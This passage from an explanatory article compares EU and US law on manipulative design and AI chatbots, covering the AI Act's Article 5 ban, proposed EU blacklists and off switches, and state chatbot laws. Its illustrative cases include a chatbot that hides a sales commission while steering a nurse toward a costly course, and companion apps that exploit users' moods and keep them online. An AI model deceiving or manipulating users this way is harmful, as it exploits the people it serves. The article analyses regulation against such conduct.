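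There is a little evidence about what people want. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that, among respondents to the Commission's consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58 per cent preferred that companies get people's agreement before exposing them to such features. But these respondents had chosen to answer a consultation and already wanted regulation, so the general public may be less keen.

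She also worries that companies will use the off switch as a defence. A manipulative feature should be illegal under Article 10 even if users can disable it, but the text does not make this clear. The same problem arises with the companion company that discloses in its terms that it uses moods. Giving the man a way to avoid an influence does not settle whether the company may use it on him if he does nothing.

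Despite such objections, consumer advocates broadly welcomed the plan. The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) backed it the day before publication. *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, from BEUC, cites a 2022 study for the Commission in which 97 per cent of the websites and apps most popular with EU consumers had at least one manipulative design feature. BEUC's director general, Agustín Reyna, said the act would give people back control over how much time and money they spend online, and called for "clear redlines" against designs that exploit vulnerabilities. EDRi's adviser also praises the blacklist. She points out that existing law often prohibits these tricks already, but that proving unfairness case by case has not stopped them.

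BEUC and EDRi therefore agree about bans and differ mainly in emphasis. As Reyna says, a right to turn features off is an improvement for people who use it, because it gives them control. It does much less for people who keep scrolling because they have stopped deciding whether to continue.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some AI manipulation. It has applied since 2 February 2025, and companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

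The article contains two relevant bans. One covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. For this ban to apply:

1. The technique must have the objective or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour.
2. It must do so by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision.
3. The person must take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
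4. The decision must cause significant harm to that person or others, or be reasonably likely to.

The other ban covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". It also applies only when the system materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm.

The words "or the effect" help the act cover cases in which software discovers a tactic that nobody at the company chose. Under the act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, the company need not have intended the harm. The text also refers to the behaviour of "a person or a group of persons" and does not mention the average consumer. A court may still imagine a typical person when deciding what impairs an informed decision, but the wording leaves more room to consider the person a system targeted.

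The requirement of significant harm excludes much of what people complain about. The man pays $15 a month and can cancel, so his subscription would almost certainly fall short. The loss of the nurse's savings on an unsuitable course might qualify, if someone could show that the chatbot's deception caused it. Under the recitals, harm from exploiting a vulnerability can accumulate over time, so a companion app that gradually cut a user off from his family might be covered. But their examples of a vulnerable social or economic situation are extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority, which are very different from having a bad evening.

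A high threshold makes sense for a ban with such large fines, and the recitals say that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. But this threshold means that the AI Act deals with a few serious cases and leaves most commercial persuasion to consumer law. Saying that the EU has already banned manipulative AI therefore overstates what Article 5 does.

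### Deception and chatbot laws in the United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 5, and its free-speech doctrine, which assumes a rational audience, makes broad limits on persuasion hard to defend. Users there depend more on a general rule against deceptive selling and on narrow state laws about chatbots.

The US rule against deception assumes a user much like the EU's average consumer. Since 1983 the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency, has judged deception by its effect on a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances or, when a practice targets a particular group, on a reasonable member of that group.

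Even a reasonable consumer can need protection from false statements. Suppose a company falsely says that its chatbot is safe for children, and a parent who reads this lets her daughter use it. The parent acted rationally, but the company misled her. An authority could act against the false statement without claiming that ordinary users can't judge what a chatbot tells them.

The chatbot laws differ in the users they assume. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to remind users at least every three hours of continuous use that they are not talking to a human. The reminder goes to adults as well as children, so legislators seem to have thought that anyone might forget this in a long conversation. Nearly everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study already knew they were not talking to a human, but those conversations were short and about policy.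 Someone who has talked to the same companion for months may know this but rarely think about it.

California's law, in force since January 2026, requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is not human only if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also send reminders every three hours to take a break. The law therefore presumes that adults can decide when to stop. The European Commission has proposed roughly the same division between adults and children for addictive design. Both states also require companion operators to have procedures for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

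Utah regulates selling more directly. Its 2025 law on mental-health chatbots forbids companies to use what a person tells the chatbot to decide which products to advertise to them or how to present the ads. A chatbot that promotes a product must also say that it is advertising and disclose any sponsorship. A similar disclosure rule would have required the nurse's chatbot to reveal its commission. But the law covers only mental-health chatbots, and it lets a company use conversations to decide when to advertise the chatbot itself. Even if a companion app counted as a mental-health chatbot, that exception might allow its midnight subscription offer.

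### Rules about users and rules about conduct

These laws differ in how much an authority has to establish about users before it can act.

| Rule | What an authority must establish about users | What it must establish about the company |
|---|---|---|
| EU general test of unfairness | The practice would distort the average consumer's decisions | It fell short of fair professional conduct |
| EU test for vulnerable groups | The practice would distort the decisions of a typical member | It could reasonably have foreseen this |
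| Blacklist (proposed) | Nothing | It did something on the list |
| Off switch (proposed) | The feature can encourage compulsive use | It provided no adequate way to turn the feature off |
| AI Act's ban on manipulation | Impaired decisions and actual or likely significant harm | Its system used a manipulative or deceptive technique |
| New York's reminders | Nothing | It did not send them |
| Utah's limit on advertising | Nothing | It used conversations to choose or tailor advertisements |

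Even rules that apply without any proof about users rest on a view of them. Legislators would have no reason to ban false claims of low stock if such claims never influenced anybody. But they make that judgement only once, when they write the rule, and a company that breaks it cannot argue in its defence that sensible customers would have ignored the claim. Five years after the fine in the Compass Banca case, by contrast, the courts were still discussing how rational a borrower is.

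Rules that list banned conduct also have a weakness, because they can catch harmless behaviour and miss new tricks. Alexandre Roure of CCIA Europe warns that a ban on repeatedly prompting users to reconsider a choice could cover reminders to turn on extra login security. Lawmakers could add an exception for such reminders, but they cannot foresee every case, and a companion app might find an unlisted way to keep people online. The Commission therefore proposes to keep the general test alongside the blacklist as a safety net. Courts would still have to imagine a user and decide how she would respond to an unlisted tactic.
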